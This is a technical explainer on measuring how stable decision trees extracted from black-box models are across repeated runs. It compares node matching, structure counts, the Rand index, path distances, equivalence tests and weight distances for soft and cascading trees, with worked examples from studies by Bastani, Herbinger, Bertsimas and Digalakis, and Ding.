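A distance of 0.5 between two trees is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart unrelated trees would be. Ding and colleagues therefore measured the distance from their trained trees to random ones. For soft trees on the landing task, this averaged 0.92, compared with 0.50 between trained trees. The random trees should have the same depth and input features as the trained trees, with weights on the same scale. The distance to random trees is a practical ceiling, although two trained trees could in principle be further apart.

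Any measure of stability should give random explanations a poor score. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) applies this test to measures of robustness to input changes, using explanations made of random numbers. The same test works for repeated runs. For a hard tree, chance agreement depends on the number of features. If every run picked its root feature at random, two runs would agree half the time with two features, but only 0.26% of the time with the 384 features in the diabetes data of Bastani and colleagues.

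Random trees are an easy baseline to beat because they don't depend on the data. A stricter baseline is to shuffle the black box's labels among the inputs and train trees in the usual way. Any similarity above chance must come from the inputs and the training algorithm, since the shuffled labels no longer carry information about the black box.

When the black box is a known tree, or can be rewritten as one, comparing each mimic tree with it can reveal runs that agree with one another but are all wrong. Ding and colleagues rewrote the hand-written controller for the landing task as a tree, but they had no official controller in tree form for their other imitation task, balancing a pole on a cart. A mimic tree can have a different structure from the source and still compute the same function, as in the majority vote example, so the analyst should also compare predictions.

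Wu and colleagues knew the rule that generated the labels in their synthetic data, and their simplest tree was consistent with it. That agreement is weaker evidence about the explanation, because the tree mimics the network, which may not have learned the rule exactly.

The analyst should also report fidelity for every run, measured on the same test inputs. If one tree differs from the rest and has much lower fidelity, its training may have failed. The analyst can reasonably exclude such runs if they set the cut-off in advance and also report the result with those runs included. Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity on 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets, separately from the trees they compared for stability. Ding and colleagues give an accuracy for each of their three depth-5 trees, all between 95% and 98%. But their main results list an average of 87.6% over five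 runs for soft trees of that depth on the same task, and they do not explain the difference.

The five main studies ran each setting between 3 and 100 times, and none measured the effects of the pseudo-sample and the black box separately.

| Study | Black box | What varied | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Random forest, apparently fixed | Pseudo-sample | 10 per algorithm and sample size |
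| Wu and colleagues | Neural network, retrained for each run | The network's starting weights | 10 |
| Zhou, Zhou and Hooker | One fixed random forest per dataset | Pseudo-sample | 100 |
| Ding and colleagues | Fixed hand-written controller | Not stated, probably starting weights and batch order | 5, plus 3 separate runs for feature importance |
| Zhou, Xu and Hooker | One fixed random forest per dataset | Pseudo-sample | 100 |

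## How to measure stability for hard decision trees

After the runs, the analyst has perhaps ten trees and needs to measure how similar any two of them are. Several measures exist, and they can rank the same pairs of trees in opposite orders. Two trees can have different first splits and still sort patients into the same groups. They can also split on the same features in the same order but make different predictions because their thresholds differ.

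### Matching nodes

Bastani and colleagues compare trees position by position:

1. Extract ten trees from the same black box with the same procedure.
2. Take two of the trees and line them up, root with root, left child with left child, and so on.
3. At each position, check whether both trees test the same feature against the same threshold.
4. Divide the number of matching positions by the number of positions compared.
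5. Do this for all 45 pairs and average the results.

A score of 1 means that every run chose the same splits. Three of the twelve equivalent trees for the majority vote show how the score behaves when the trees differ:

| Position | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Age | Age | Cholesterol |
| After "yes" at the root | Cholesterol | Smoking | Age |
| After "yes", then "no" | Smoking | Cholesterol | Smoking |
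| After "no" at the root | Cholesterol | Cholesterol | Age |
| After "no", then "yes" | Smoking | Smoking | Smoking |

Trees A and B differ only in the order of two questions for patients over 50, so they match at three of five positions, or 60%. Trees A and C have different roots and match at two of five, or 40%.

Both matches between Trees A and C are smoking questions, but different patients reach them. In Tree A, the patients who reach the smoking question after a "yes" and then a "no" are over 50 with normal cholesterol. In Tree C, the patients at that position have high cholesterol and are not over 50, so no patient can reach both nodes. The two groups are swapped at the other smoking position. Both trees therefore use the smoking question for the same patients, but the measure pairs the wrong nodes.

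Any two different trees among the twelve match at three positions or one if they have the same root, and at two, one or none if they don't. If every run picked one of the twelve at random, the average score would be $1/3$. A reader would probably call that procedure very unstable. The first question would indeed vary between runs, but the predictions would never change.

The score also tends to fall as trees get deeper. Suppose that two runs choose the same split with probability $q$ if all the splits above it match, and that nothing matches below a mismatch. For a full tree with $L$ levels of splits, the expected score is

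$$\frac{1}{2^L-1}\sum_{d=1}^{L}2^{d-1}q^d$$

With $q = 0.9$, this gives 0.90 for a single split, 0.71 for four levels and 0.59 for six. The procedure is equally reliable at each split in all three cases, so node-match scores for trees of different depths are hard to compare. More than half the splits in a full tree are at its lowest level, where a mismatch affects the fewest inputs. An analyst can report a score for each level, or weight each node by the share of inputs that reach it. Weighting raises the four-level score from 0.71 to 0.77.

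Comparing trees with different shapes requires a rule for positions where only one tree has a split. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm always expands the leaf where a split lowers impurity most, so two trees of the same size may have splits in different positions. Suppose two trees have 15 splits each, with 12 positions in common, and the splits match at 9 of those. Dividing by the common positions gives 75%, but dividing by all 18 positions where at least one tree has a split gives 50%. Bastani and colleagues do not say which they did. Dividing by all the positions seems better, because a reader would notice a question that appears in only one tree.

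### The extraction algorithm and its results

Bastani and colleagues used the measure to test an extraction algorithm that gives every split the same amount of data, regardless of its depth. The algorithm starts from the mixture of Gaussian distributions described earlier, in which the features are independent within each component.

The questions above a node restrict each feature to an interval, such as age above 50. The algorithm draws $n$ new artificial patients whose features all fall within these intervals. The black box labels them, and the algorithm uses these labels to choose the split. It draws another $n$ patients to decide which leaf to expand.

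Because the features are independent within each component, drawing from inside a box is simple. Let component $j$ have weight $\phi_j$, and let $F_{ji}(v)$ be the probability that a draw from it has a value of at most $v$ for feature $i$. If the box confines feature $i$ to the interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$, the component's weight inside the box is proportional to

$$\phi_j\prod_i\left[F_{ji}(t_i)-F_{ji}(s_i)\right]$$

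The product is the probability that a draw from component $j$ lands in the box. The algorithm picks a component according to these weights and then draws each feature from its bell curve, cut off at the ends of the interval so that every draw lands in the box.

The baseline was Breiman and Shang's 1996 "born-again" algorithm. It uses rejection sampling, drawing patients from the whole distribution and discarding those who do not meet the conditions for reaching the node. If every split divides the patients evenly, one in 32 reaches a node five levels below the root, so 2,000 draws leave about 63 patients there. Bastani and colleagues gave the baseline the same Gaussian mixture as their own algorithm.

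They extracted ten trees with each algorithm from the random forest that predicts diabetes risk. The average node-match scores were:

| $n$ | Bastani and colleagues' algorithm | Born-again algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

In a separate comparison on the same task, their trees also had higher fidelity than the born-again trees at every size tested, so lower fidelity does not explain their greater stability.

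Part of the gap may arise because the new algorithm uses more labels. It draws $n$ patients for each split, whereas $n$ may be the baseline's total for the whole tree. In that case, a tree with 15 splits would use at least 30,000 labels at $n = 2{,}000$, more than the baseline used at $n = 20{,}000$. The fairest comparison would then be 0.52 against 0.25, which is still about double.

Bastani and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between pairs or how large the trees in this test were. If the trees had four full levels, the chance of repeating a split under the simple model above would be about 81% for a score of 0.52 and 88% for a score of 0.67. Even with ten times as many samples, two trees differed at a third of their positions on average.

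### The convergence theorem

Bastani and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens as $n$ grows. They compare the extracted tree $T$ with the tree $T^*$ that the same greedy procedure would produce from unlimited data. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a sample size at which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P\left(T(x) = T^*(x)\right) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

They take this to suggest that the trees should become more and more stable with more samples.

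By the bound given earlier, two runs this close to $T^*$ agree on at least a fraction $1-2\epsilon$ of inputs, but their nodes need not match, because the guarantee covers only predictions. The majority-vote trees, for example, agree on every input but can have no matching nodes. The theorem also doesn't guarantee high fidelity, since $T^*$ is only the best that the greedy procedure can do at a given size.

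The proof supports a stronger conclusion than the theorem. The argument, which works down from the root, is that with enough samples each node of $T$ tests the same feature as the corresponding node of $T^*$, and its threshold approaches the one in $T^*$ but may never equal it. On continuous features, the score should therefore rise with sample size if the measure compares only features or allows a small difference in thresholds, but the argument gives no reason to expect a rise if thresholds must be identical.

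The theorem also assumes that every node has a single best split. Bastani and colleagues consider an exact tie very unlikely in practice. For the majority vote, all three features tie at the root, so there is no single $T^*$ to converge to. Ties also arise whenever all the inputs at a node have the same label, because no split can then lower the impurity. The algorithm stops splitting at such a node, but the theorem covers only complete trees, which have every node down to a fixed depth, so strictly speaking it does not apply if a node above that depth contains only one label.

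Near ties are a bigger practical problem. The theorem allows them but does not give the number of samples they require. In Zhou, Xu and Hooker's statistical model, halving the best candidate's lead roughly quadruples the number of samples needed for the same chance of choosing that candidate.

### Thresholds on continuous features

Exact matching probably worked for the diabetes trees because most features are diagnoses and medications, which a patient either has or does not have. Two runs that split on the same diagnosis will usually divide the patients the same way.

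With a continuous feature such as age, however, one run might split at 50.2 years and another at 50.6. Hardly any patients fall between the two, and a doctor would read both as "over 50", but the node-match measure counts them as a complete mismatch. If each run takes its thresholds from a fresh continuous sample, thresholds from different runs will almost never be identical. A procedure that produced practically the same tree in every run could then score close to zero.

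The remedy is to count two nodes as matching if they test the same feature and their thresholds are close enough. It is better to measure closeness by the share of inputs that lie between the thresholds than in the feature's units, since a difference of 2 means something different for age than for a blood value. One could, for example, accept two thresholds if less than 1% of the inputs lie between them.

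Any tolerance is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to report the score for several values, including one where thresholds are ignored. If the score is low when thresholds must match exactly but high when they are ignored, the trees from different runs split on the same features at different thresholds. If it is low in both cases, the trees split on different features.

Another option is to round thresholds to a fixed grid, such as whole years. This is simple, but 50.4 and 50.6 would still count as different because they round to 50 and 51. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker avoid most of the problem by considering only split thresholds based on the real records, so different runs choose from the same list.

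### Counting distinct structures

An analyst can also group identical trees instead of scoring pairs, then report the number of distinct structures and the share of runs that produced the most common one. Both numbers are easy to explain to non-statisticians.

The result depends on when two trees count as identical. *Approximation Trees* requires every feature and threshold to match. Zhou, Xu and Hooker require the same feature at each split but ignore the thresholds, because they are interested in the interpretation a structure implies. Their rule groups a tree that splits at age 30 with one that splits at age 70, although a doctor would read the two quite differently. It also never gives more groups than exact matching does, so counts from the two studies are not directly comparable.

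A tolerance on thresholds does not work well here because the trees do not fall into clear groups. If thresholds may differ by up to three years, a tree that splits at 50 matches one that splits at 52, which matches one that splits at 54, but the trees that split at 50 and 54 do not match. An average over pairs of trees avoids this problem.

The number of distinct structures also grows with the number of runs. If each run picked one of the twelve majority-vote trees at random, ten runs would produce about seven different trees on average, and a hundred runs would almost certainly produce all twelve. Counts from two procedures are therefore comparable only if both procedures had the same number of runs. The chance that two runs produce the same tree does not depend on the number of runs.

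Counting also ignores any splits that two different trees share. This matters more for large trees, because the number of possible structures grows quickly with size. A full tree with three levels has seven splits, so with five features there are $5^7 = 78{,}125$ ways to assign features to them, even ignoring thresholds. A count is most useful for small trees, or when the analyst wants to know how often a particular published tree would reappear.

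### Comparing how trees group the inputs

A tree divides the inputs into groups, one for each leaf. Herbinger and colleagues consider two trees to have the same interpretation if they divide the inputs in the same way, whatever order they ask the questions in. To compare two trees, they run both on an additional evaluation dataset and calculate the Rand index, a measure from the study of clustering:

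$$RI = \frac{n_{11}+n_{00}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations in the evaluation data, $n_{11}$ is the number of pairs of observations that share a leaf in both trees, and $n_{00}$ is the number of pairs in different leaves in both trees. An index of 1 means the two trees form exactly the same groups.

Eight patients, one for each combination of the three risk factors in the majority vote, form 28 pairs. Trees A and C put the same patients together in every leaf, so their index is 1. Trees A and B group 26 of the 28 pairs in the same way, which gives 0.93. The node-match measure ranks the two pairs of trees in the opposite order, with 60% for Trees A and B and 40% for Trees A and C. The twelve trees form nine different groupings, even though they all compute the same function.

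The Rand index can look high by chance. If two unrelated trees each divide the inputs into $B$ equally large leaves, their expected index for a large dataset is about

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \left(1-\frac{1}{B}\right)^2$$

The Rand index expected by chance is 0.63 for two trees with four leaves each and 0.87 for two with fourteen, because most pairs of inputs are in different leaves of both trees. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compare only trees with the same number of leaves. That makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but a score of 0.87 may still mean no similarity beyond chance. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by setting the value expected by chance to zero.

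Leaving out pairs of trees with different numbers of leaves also hides instability in tree size, so Herbinger and colleagues report how much the number of leaves varies between runs.

They used both measures to compare four algorithms, SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. All four build model-based trees, which have a small linear formula in each leaf instead of a single answer. SLIM tries every possible split and keeps the best, much as CART does. The others use statistical tests to choose a feature and then look for a threshold on it.

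Herbinger and colleagues simulated three kinds of data:

- In the smooth scenario, the effect of one feature changes gradually with the value of another.
- In the categorical scenario, the data have four subgroups, each with its own linear formula.
- The mixed scenario combines both kinds of effect.

Each of the 100 repetitions used 1,000 observations for training and 500 for testing. The black box was either a fairly simple statistical model or XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small trees. The black boxes' accuracy varies between repetitions, so Herbinger and colleagues apparently trained a new one each time. If so, their results reflect variation in the black box as well as in the mimic trees.

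These are the results for XGBoost in the smooth scenario, with settings that gave all four algorithms trees of similar size:

| Algorithm | Average number of leaves | Range | Average fidelity ($R^2$, test data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 | 8–17 | 0.991 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 | 8–17 | 0.991 |
| MOB | 12.9 | 11–15 | 0.991 |
| CTree | 14.1 | 11–17 | 0.990 |

Fidelity is nearly the same for all four, but tree size varies more for SLIM and GUIDE than for the other two. The variation is much larger when a split must improve the fit by at least 10% instead of 5%. SLIM and GUIDE trees then have between 2 and 14 leaves, although their average fidelity is still about 0.98. A single SLIM run with this setting could produce a tree with one split or one with more than ten.

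In Herbinger and colleagues' plots of the Rand index, MOB and CTree were also more stable in this scenario, but only for trees with few leaves. The difference shrank as the trees grew, and it did not appear when the black box was a linear model. In the mixed scenario, MOB and CTree were again more stable on average for a given number of leaves.

In the categorical scenario, by contrast, with the 5% setting and XGBoost as the black box, SLIM and GUIDE produced four leaves in every run, matching the four subgroups in the data. MOB and CTree, whose number of leaves varied strongly, tended to split on a feature that does not define the subgroups and needed many more splits to reach similar fidelity. None of the four algorithms was the most stable in every scenario, so an analyst should measure stability on the black box in question rather than rely on an algorithm's general reputation.

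The Rand index does not depend on the leaves' contents. Two trees that form the same groups but give them opposite labels still have an index of 1. For model-based trees, the linear formulas in the leaves could also change from run to run without affecting the index.

### Distances between whole trees

A distance between whole trees can take into account both the groups and their labels. Edit distance, a general measure for tree-shaped data, counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another, such as inserting, deleting or relabelling a node. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, object that edit distance depends heavily on how a tree is written down and treats logically equivalent trees as different.

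Their own distance starts from the paths. A path runs from the root to a leaf, and they describe it by the range it allows for each feature and the label at its end. The order of the questions plays no part. For numerical features, the distance between path $p$ and path $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=\sum_j\frac{|u_j^p-u_j^q|+|l_j^p-l_j^q|}{2(u_j-l_j)}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\left[k^p\neq k^q\right]$$

where $l_j^p$ and $u_j^p$ are the lowest and highest values of feature $j$ that path $p$ allows, $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the limits of the feature itself, and $k^p$ is the path's label. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in labels counts. For a categorical feature, the distance is the number of categories that only one of the two paths allows, divided by the total number of categories.

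A computer then matches the paths of one tree with those of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, a standard optimisation problem that it can solve quickly. If one tree has more paths, each unmatched path adds a penalty that depends on how much of the feature ranges it covers. Finally, Bertsimas and Digalakis divide the total by $2^D(2D+\lambda)$, an upper limit for trees of depth $D$, and report the result as a percentage.

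Trees A and C have the same paths in a different order, so their distance is zero. Trees A and B are also equivalent, but two of their paths cover different groups of patients. With $\lambda = 6$, which gives ranges and labels equal weight at depth 3, their distance is 1 out of a possible 96, or about 1%. Bertsimas and Digalakis say that their encoding overcomes the problem with equivalent trees, but it does so only for trees that form the same groups. Still, 1% is small compared with the 6.3% distance that would result from changing Tree A's predictions by giving one leaf the opposite label.

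Bertsimas and Digalakis trained trees on half of the data about sarcoma patients and then retrained them on all of it. These trees predicted real outcomes rather than the outputs of a black box, but the distance works the same way for mimic trees. With ordinary cross-validation, the first tree had a depth of 4 and used five features, while the second had a depth of 2 and used two. The distance between them was 11.21%. A procedure designed for stability produced a second pair that differed only in one threshold, which moved by about 7% of the feature's range. The distance between these trees was 0.18%.

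A distance of 11% is larger than it sounds because the upper limit is very loose, as Bertsimas and Digalakis point out. When they let all the thresholds in a tree vary by 50% on average, the expected distance was only 12.5%. As with other scores, the distance to random trees gives a better idea of what counts as large.

This distance needs no tolerance, because a small shift in a threshold adds only a small amount to it. But it measures the shift relative to the feature's full range and ignores how many inputs the shift affects. If one patient has a blood value ten times higher than everyone else's, the range becomes very wide, and even large differences between thresholds appear small. Using a range that covers, say, 99% of the inputs would reduce this problem.

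### Comparing what the trees compute

An analyst can also ignore the trees' structure and compare their predictions. The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which two trees give the same label, which is 100% for every pair of majority-vote trees. Bertsimas and Digalakis call this kind of measure semantic stability, and it works for any type of model.

An analyst can prove that two trees compute the same function by using the leaf-by-leaf comparison described earlier. *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (2020) introduces a related construction, a "distinguishing tree" that follows both trees at once and tracks the feature values along each path. The two trees are equivalent if and only if they assign the same class at the end of every path through the distinguishing tree.

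Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that this question can always be settled in polynomial time, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the trees. They were responding to McTavish and colleagues, whose method turns each tree into a logical formula of minimum size and compares the formulas. That method can be extremely slow because it first lists every minimal rule that guarantees a label. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees with $2r+1$ yes/no features and $6r+3$ nodes that have at least $2^r$ such rules. With $r = 20$, a tree of 123 nodes has more than a million.

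The method of McTavish and colleagues can also wrongly report that two equivalent trees are different. This can happen when a function has several shortest formulas and the software does not always pick the same one. The method never reports that two trees are equivalent when they are not.

For small trees, the full list of minimal rules is useful in itself, because it is the same for all equivalent trees. For the majority vote, the rules for "high risk" are:

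- over 50 and high cholesterol
- over 50 and smokes
- high cholesterol and smokes

All twelve trees lead to these three rules, so an analyst who finds twelve structures in repeated runs could give the doctors one list instead of an arbitrary tree. McTavish and colleagues found that equivalent trees can make up a substantial share of the near-optimal trees for a dataset, so this situation may not be rare. When it occurs, a count of distinct structures can greatly overstate how many different functions the runs produced.

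An equivalence test shows only whether two trees agree on every input, so they fail it even if they differ only on an unusual input, such as a five-year-old who has smoked for 20 years. Adding up the probabilities of all the regions where the trees disagree is more informative. Each region is a box because it is the overlap of one leaf from each tree. If the inputs come from a Gaussian mixture like the one Bastani and colleagues use, the product inside their sampling formula gives the box's probability under each component. Multiplying these probabilities by the component weights and summing over all components and boxes gives the exact share of inputs on which the trees disagree, without a test sample.

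### Choosing a measure

Reporting one measure of structure alongside prediction agreement usually makes sense. If both are low, the runs produce different functions. If only the structural score is low, the trees may represent nearly the same function in different ways, which an equivalence test or a comparison of groups can help confirm. If the structure looks stable when thresholds are ignored but the predictions do not, the analyst should check the thresholds and leaf labels.

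| Measure | What it counts | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node match, exact thresholds | Positions with the same feature and threshold | Which inputs reach each node, and whether the trees are equivalent | People read the tree from the top, and most features are yes/no |
| Node match with a tolerance | Positions with the same feature and a similar threshold | The same as above, plus small shifts in thresholds | People read the tree from the top, and some features are continuous |
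| Number of distinct structures | Trees that are completely identical, with or without thresholds | How much the other trees have in common | The trees are small, or the claim concerns one particular tree |
| Rand index | Pairs of inputs that both trees group in the same way | The order of the questions and the contents of the leaves | The explanation is a description of groups |
| Range of leaf counts | Differences in size | Features, thresholds and predictions | As a quick check alongside the Rand index |
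| Path distance | Differences in the ranges and labels of matched paths | The order of the questions and the number of inputs affected | The trees differ in size or have continuous features |
| Agreement between predictions | Inputs that get the same label | The structure | The tree's predictions matter more than its layout |
| Equivalence test | Whether the trees agree on every possible input | How much non-equivalent trees differ | To find out whether different trees are the same function |

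## How to measure stability for differentiable trees

Most measures for hard trees rely on each node testing a single feature. In a differentiable tree, each node combines all the features in a weighted sum, so two nodes can resemble each other to any degree. Ding and colleagues therefore compare the nodes' weights, using a distance that works for both soft and cascading decision trees.

### How a soft decision tree works

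A soft decision tree has the same shape as a hard one, but its nodes send an input left or right with a probability. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, define the probability of going right at node $i$ as

$$p_i(x)=\sigma\left(\beta\,(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w_i$ contains one weight per feature, and the bias $b_i$ acts as the threshold. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%. A larger $\beta$ makes the split sharper, and a very large $\beta$ makes it almost a hard split.

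Suppose the root of the hospital's tree gives 2 points for being over 50, 1.5 for high cholesterol and 1 for smoking, with a bias of $-2$ and $\beta = 1$. A non-smoker over 50 with high cholesterol scores $2 + 1.5 - 2 = 1.5$, so the patient goes right with a probability of 0.82. If the next node sends this patient right to a leaf with a probability of 0.90, the chance of reaching that leaf, called its path probability, is $0.82 \times 0.90 = 0.74$. Every patient reaches every leaf with some probability, and each patient's path probabilities add up to 1.

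Each leaf stores a fixed probability for each answer, such as 95% for "high risk". The tree's prediction can be the average over all leaves, weighted by path probability, or the answer of the most probable leaf. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate, but explaining the average involves every node in the tree. They therefore use the most probable leaf, which can be explained by a single path.

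Weighted sums can make a tree much smaller. The majority vote from earlier needs five nodes in a hard tree but only one in a soft tree. That node has a weight of 1 for each risk factor and a bias of $-1.5$, so the sum is positive exactly when a patient has at least two risk factors.

### Training by gradient descent

Training a soft tree adjusts all the nodes together instead of choosing one split at a time:

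1. Choose the depth and give every weight a random starting value.
2. Take a batch of inputs with the black box's answers and compute the tree's path probabilities.
3. Compute a loss, which is high if the tree's answers differ from the black box's.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Continue with the next batch, usually for many passes through the data.

If the black box gives answer $k$ a probability of $T_k$ and leaf $\ell$ gives it $Q_k^\ell$, the loss that Frosst and Hinton describe is

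$$L(x)=-\sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\sum_k T_k\log Q_k^\ell$$

where $P^\ell(x)$ is the path probability. The loss is low when the leaves that an input is likely to reach give answers close to the black box's. (The formula printed in their paper has an extra logarithm around the whole sum, which must be a mistake because the sum is never positive.)

Training can reach different solutions depending on the initial weights. Frosst and Hinton found that trees tended to get stuck with nodes that sent almost every input down the same branch. The gradient at such a node is close to zero, so its weights hardly change. They added a penalty that encourages each node to use both branches about equally, and halved the penalty's strength at each level down the tree.

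Frosst and Hinton also read their trees as explanations. They trained a tree of depth 8 on positions from the game Connect Four, using a neural network's predictions. From the weights of the tree's root, they concluded that there are two types of game, one with pieces at the edges of the board and one with pieces in the centre. They do not report whether a second run produced the same root.

The code released for Ding and colleagues' experiments, *Cascading Decision Tree*, makes it clearer what varied between runs. The training script runs each setting five times without setting a seed, so each run starts from new random weights and shuffles the training data into a new order.

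### How a cascading decision tree works

A cascading decision tree consists of two soft trees in sequence. The first, the feature learning tree, sends an input to a leaf that contains a few formulas instead of an answer. Each formula computes an intermediate feature, which is a weighted sum of the original features. The second, the decision making tree, uses only these intermediate features to choose an answer.

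Ding and colleagues got the idea for cascading trees from the hand-written controller for the landing task. When they rewrote it as a tree, the same groups of nodes appeared on several branches. The controller first calculates two quantities, roughly how much the spacecraft should turn and how much it should hover, and then uses them to choose an action. A soft tree has to learn the repeated part separately on each branch, whereas a cascading tree learns it only once.

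Cascading trees use fewer parameters than soft trees. On the landing task, a soft tree of depth 6 has 823 parameters and a fidelity of 88.7%. A cascading tree with two parts of depth 3, written 3+3, and two intermediate features has 244 parameters and a slightly higher fidelity of 90.4%.

However, the intermediate features make runs harder to compare. Suppose one run learns a feature, and another learns twice that feature but gives it half the weight in the decision making tree. The two trees make identical decisions, but their weights differ. With several intermediate features, one run can also learn mixtures of another run's features and adjust its weights so that the decisions stay the same. To avoid this problem, Ding and colleagues convert the decision making tree's weights back into weights on the original features. If a node computes $w'\cdot f$ and the intermediate features are $f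 = Tx$, its weights on the original features are $w'T$. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves this product unchanged.

### Why exact node matching fails

A soft tree of depth 4 for the landing task has 15 nodes, each with eight weights and a bias. These are real numbers that depend on every step of training, so two runs might end with weights of 0.731 and 0.729 for the same feature. All nine numbers in a node would almost never be equal across runs. The share of exactly matching nodes would therefore be zero for practically any procedure, however stable.

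With hard trees, one can avoid this problem by ignoring thresholds and checking only whether two nodes test the same feature. This does not work for soft trees because every node uses every feature, so all nodes would match.

Some of the earlier measures still work. Prediction agreement applies to any model, and the Rand index applies if we assign each input to its most probable leaf. But neither compares the weights, which are what people read when they interpret a soft tree.

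### The distance between two trees' weights

Ding and colleagues first normalise each node's weight vector so that only its direction matters. This is sensible because doubling a node's weights and bias makes the split sharper without moving the boundary between left and right. They then match each vector to the nearest one in the other tree.

Let tree $L$ have normalised weight vectors $l_1,\dots,l_M$ and tree $X$ have $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The distance is

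$$D(L,X)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{m}\lVert l_m-x_n\rVert_1+\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\min_{n}\lVert l_m-x_n\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries. The first sum finds the nearest vector in $L$ for each vector in $X$, and the second does the reverse. $D$ is the average of the two directions. If the absolute weights in each vector add up to 1, $D$ lies between 0 and 2.

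Take two small trees with two features and two nodes each:

$$L=\{(1,0),\,(0,1)\},\qquad X=\{(0.8,0.2),\,(0.1,0.9)\}$$

| | $(0.8, 0.2)$ | $(0.1, 0.9)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | **0.4** | 1.8 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1.6 | **0.2** |

The nearest vector to $(1,0)$ is $(0.8,0.2)$, at a distance of 0.4, and the nearest to $(0,1)$ is $(0.1,0.9)$, at 0.2. The average is 0.3. The matches are the same in the other direction, so $D = 0.30$.

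The formula above corrects two apparent mistakes in the paper. Ding and colleagues define $M$ and $N$ as numbers of learners, but the minimum only makes sense if it runs over the nodes of a tree. The indices in their second sum are also swapped. As printed, the second sum repeats the first when the two trees are the same size, so $D$ measures only how close $X$'s vectors are to $L$. The swap would not change an average over imitators that includes each pair in both orders, but it could change the distances to other kinds of tree.

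Ding and colleagues also do not specify how they normalise the vectors. The example uses vectors whose absolute entries add up to 1. Dividing by the Euclidean length instead would give larger distances between vectors that spread their weight over many features. Anyone comparing a new result with theirs should therefore recompute the distance to random trees instead of relying on the published numbers.

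It is also unclear whether the distance includes the bias. In the released code, the function that returns a cascading tree's weights omits the bias by default. If the distance also omits it, a node that splits at age 30 and one that splits at age 70 count as identical. An analyst who cares about thresholds would then have to compare them separately.

### Where the distance goes wrong

The distance can be large even when two trees compute the same function. For example, we can negate the first vector in $X$ to get $(-0.8,-0.2)$, negate its bias, and swap the two branches below it. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1-\sigma(z)$, every input still reaches each leaf with the same probability.

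The nearest vector to $(1,0)$ is now $(0.1,0.9)$, at a distance of 1.8, while $(0,1)$ is still 0.2 from its match, so the average distance from $L$ to $X$ is 1.0. The reversed vector is 2.0 from both vectors in $L$, and the other vector in $X$ is still 0.2 from its match, so the average from $X$ to $L$ is 1.1. $D$ therefore rises from 0.30 to 1.05, although no prediction has changed.

Reversing any set of nodes leaves the tree's function unchanged, so a tree with 15 nodes can be written in $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ equivalent ways. The random starting weights may well decide which of these a run ends up with. Suppose each tree has a single node and every run finds the same boundary, but with a random sign. Half the pairs then have a distance of 0 and half have a distance of 2, so the average distance is 1 even though the procedure is perfectly stable.

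The analyst can fix this by using the smaller of $\lVert l-x\rVert_1$ and $\lVert l+x\rVert_1$ for each pair of vectors, which ignores the sign. In the example, $D$ then returns to 0.30. This rule also reduces the distance to random trees, so the analyst has to recompute it.

Two trees with the same predictions can be far apart even without a reversed sign. For example, the two points systems for the majority vote, one with 1, 10 and 10 points and the other with 7 points each, are single-node trees. After normalisation their weights are about $(0.05, 0.48, 0.48)$ and $(0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$, so $D = 0.57$. A large distance is appropriate here if doctors read the weights as importance, since they would draw different conclusions from the two systems. But it doesn't mean that the trees behave differently.

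The opposite error is also possible, because $D$ ignores where a node is in the tree. Written as weight vectors, the twelve hard trees for the majority vote all consist of the same three vectors, one each for age, cholesterol and smoking. The distance between any two of the trees is therefore zero, even if one tests age first and the other tests it last. A reader who takes the root as the most important feature would get different explanations from those two trees.

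$D$ also ignores the leaves. Swapping "high risk" and "low risk" in every leaf of a tree reverses all its predictions, but the distance between the original tree and the swapped one is zero. The analyst should always report prediction agreement alongside $D$.

Finally, the distance counts every node equally, including nodes that almost no input reaches. The weights of these nodes barely affect the loss, so they may stay close to their random starting values. Suppose 6 of 15 nodes are of this kind and each is 0.92 away from its nearest match, while the other nine match perfectly. The distance would be $0.4 \times 0.92 \approx 0.37$, even though the trees differ only in nodes that almost no input reaches. Weighting each node by the share of inputs that reach it would avoid this.

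### Results for CartPole and LunarLander

Ding and colleagues used two standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, based on four measurements. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft using eight measurements and four possible actions. They say the training data for each task was 10,000 episodes recorded from heuristic agents, which follow hand-written rules. According to the released code, however, the CartPole data came from a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because no heuristic agent was available.

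They trained five trees per setting. The table shows the trees' average distances, together with fidelity figures from a patent application on the same method, *System And Method For Cascading Decision Trees For Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Fidelity is averaged over three runs according to the application, but over five according to the paper.

| Task | Tree | Fidelity (%) | Distance to other imitators | Distance to random trees | Distance to heuristic tree |
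|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Soft, depth 3 | 94.5 ± 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.90 ± 0.10 | – |
| CartPole | Cascading, 1+2 | 95.4 ± 1.1 | 0.07 | 1.05 ± 0.15 | – |
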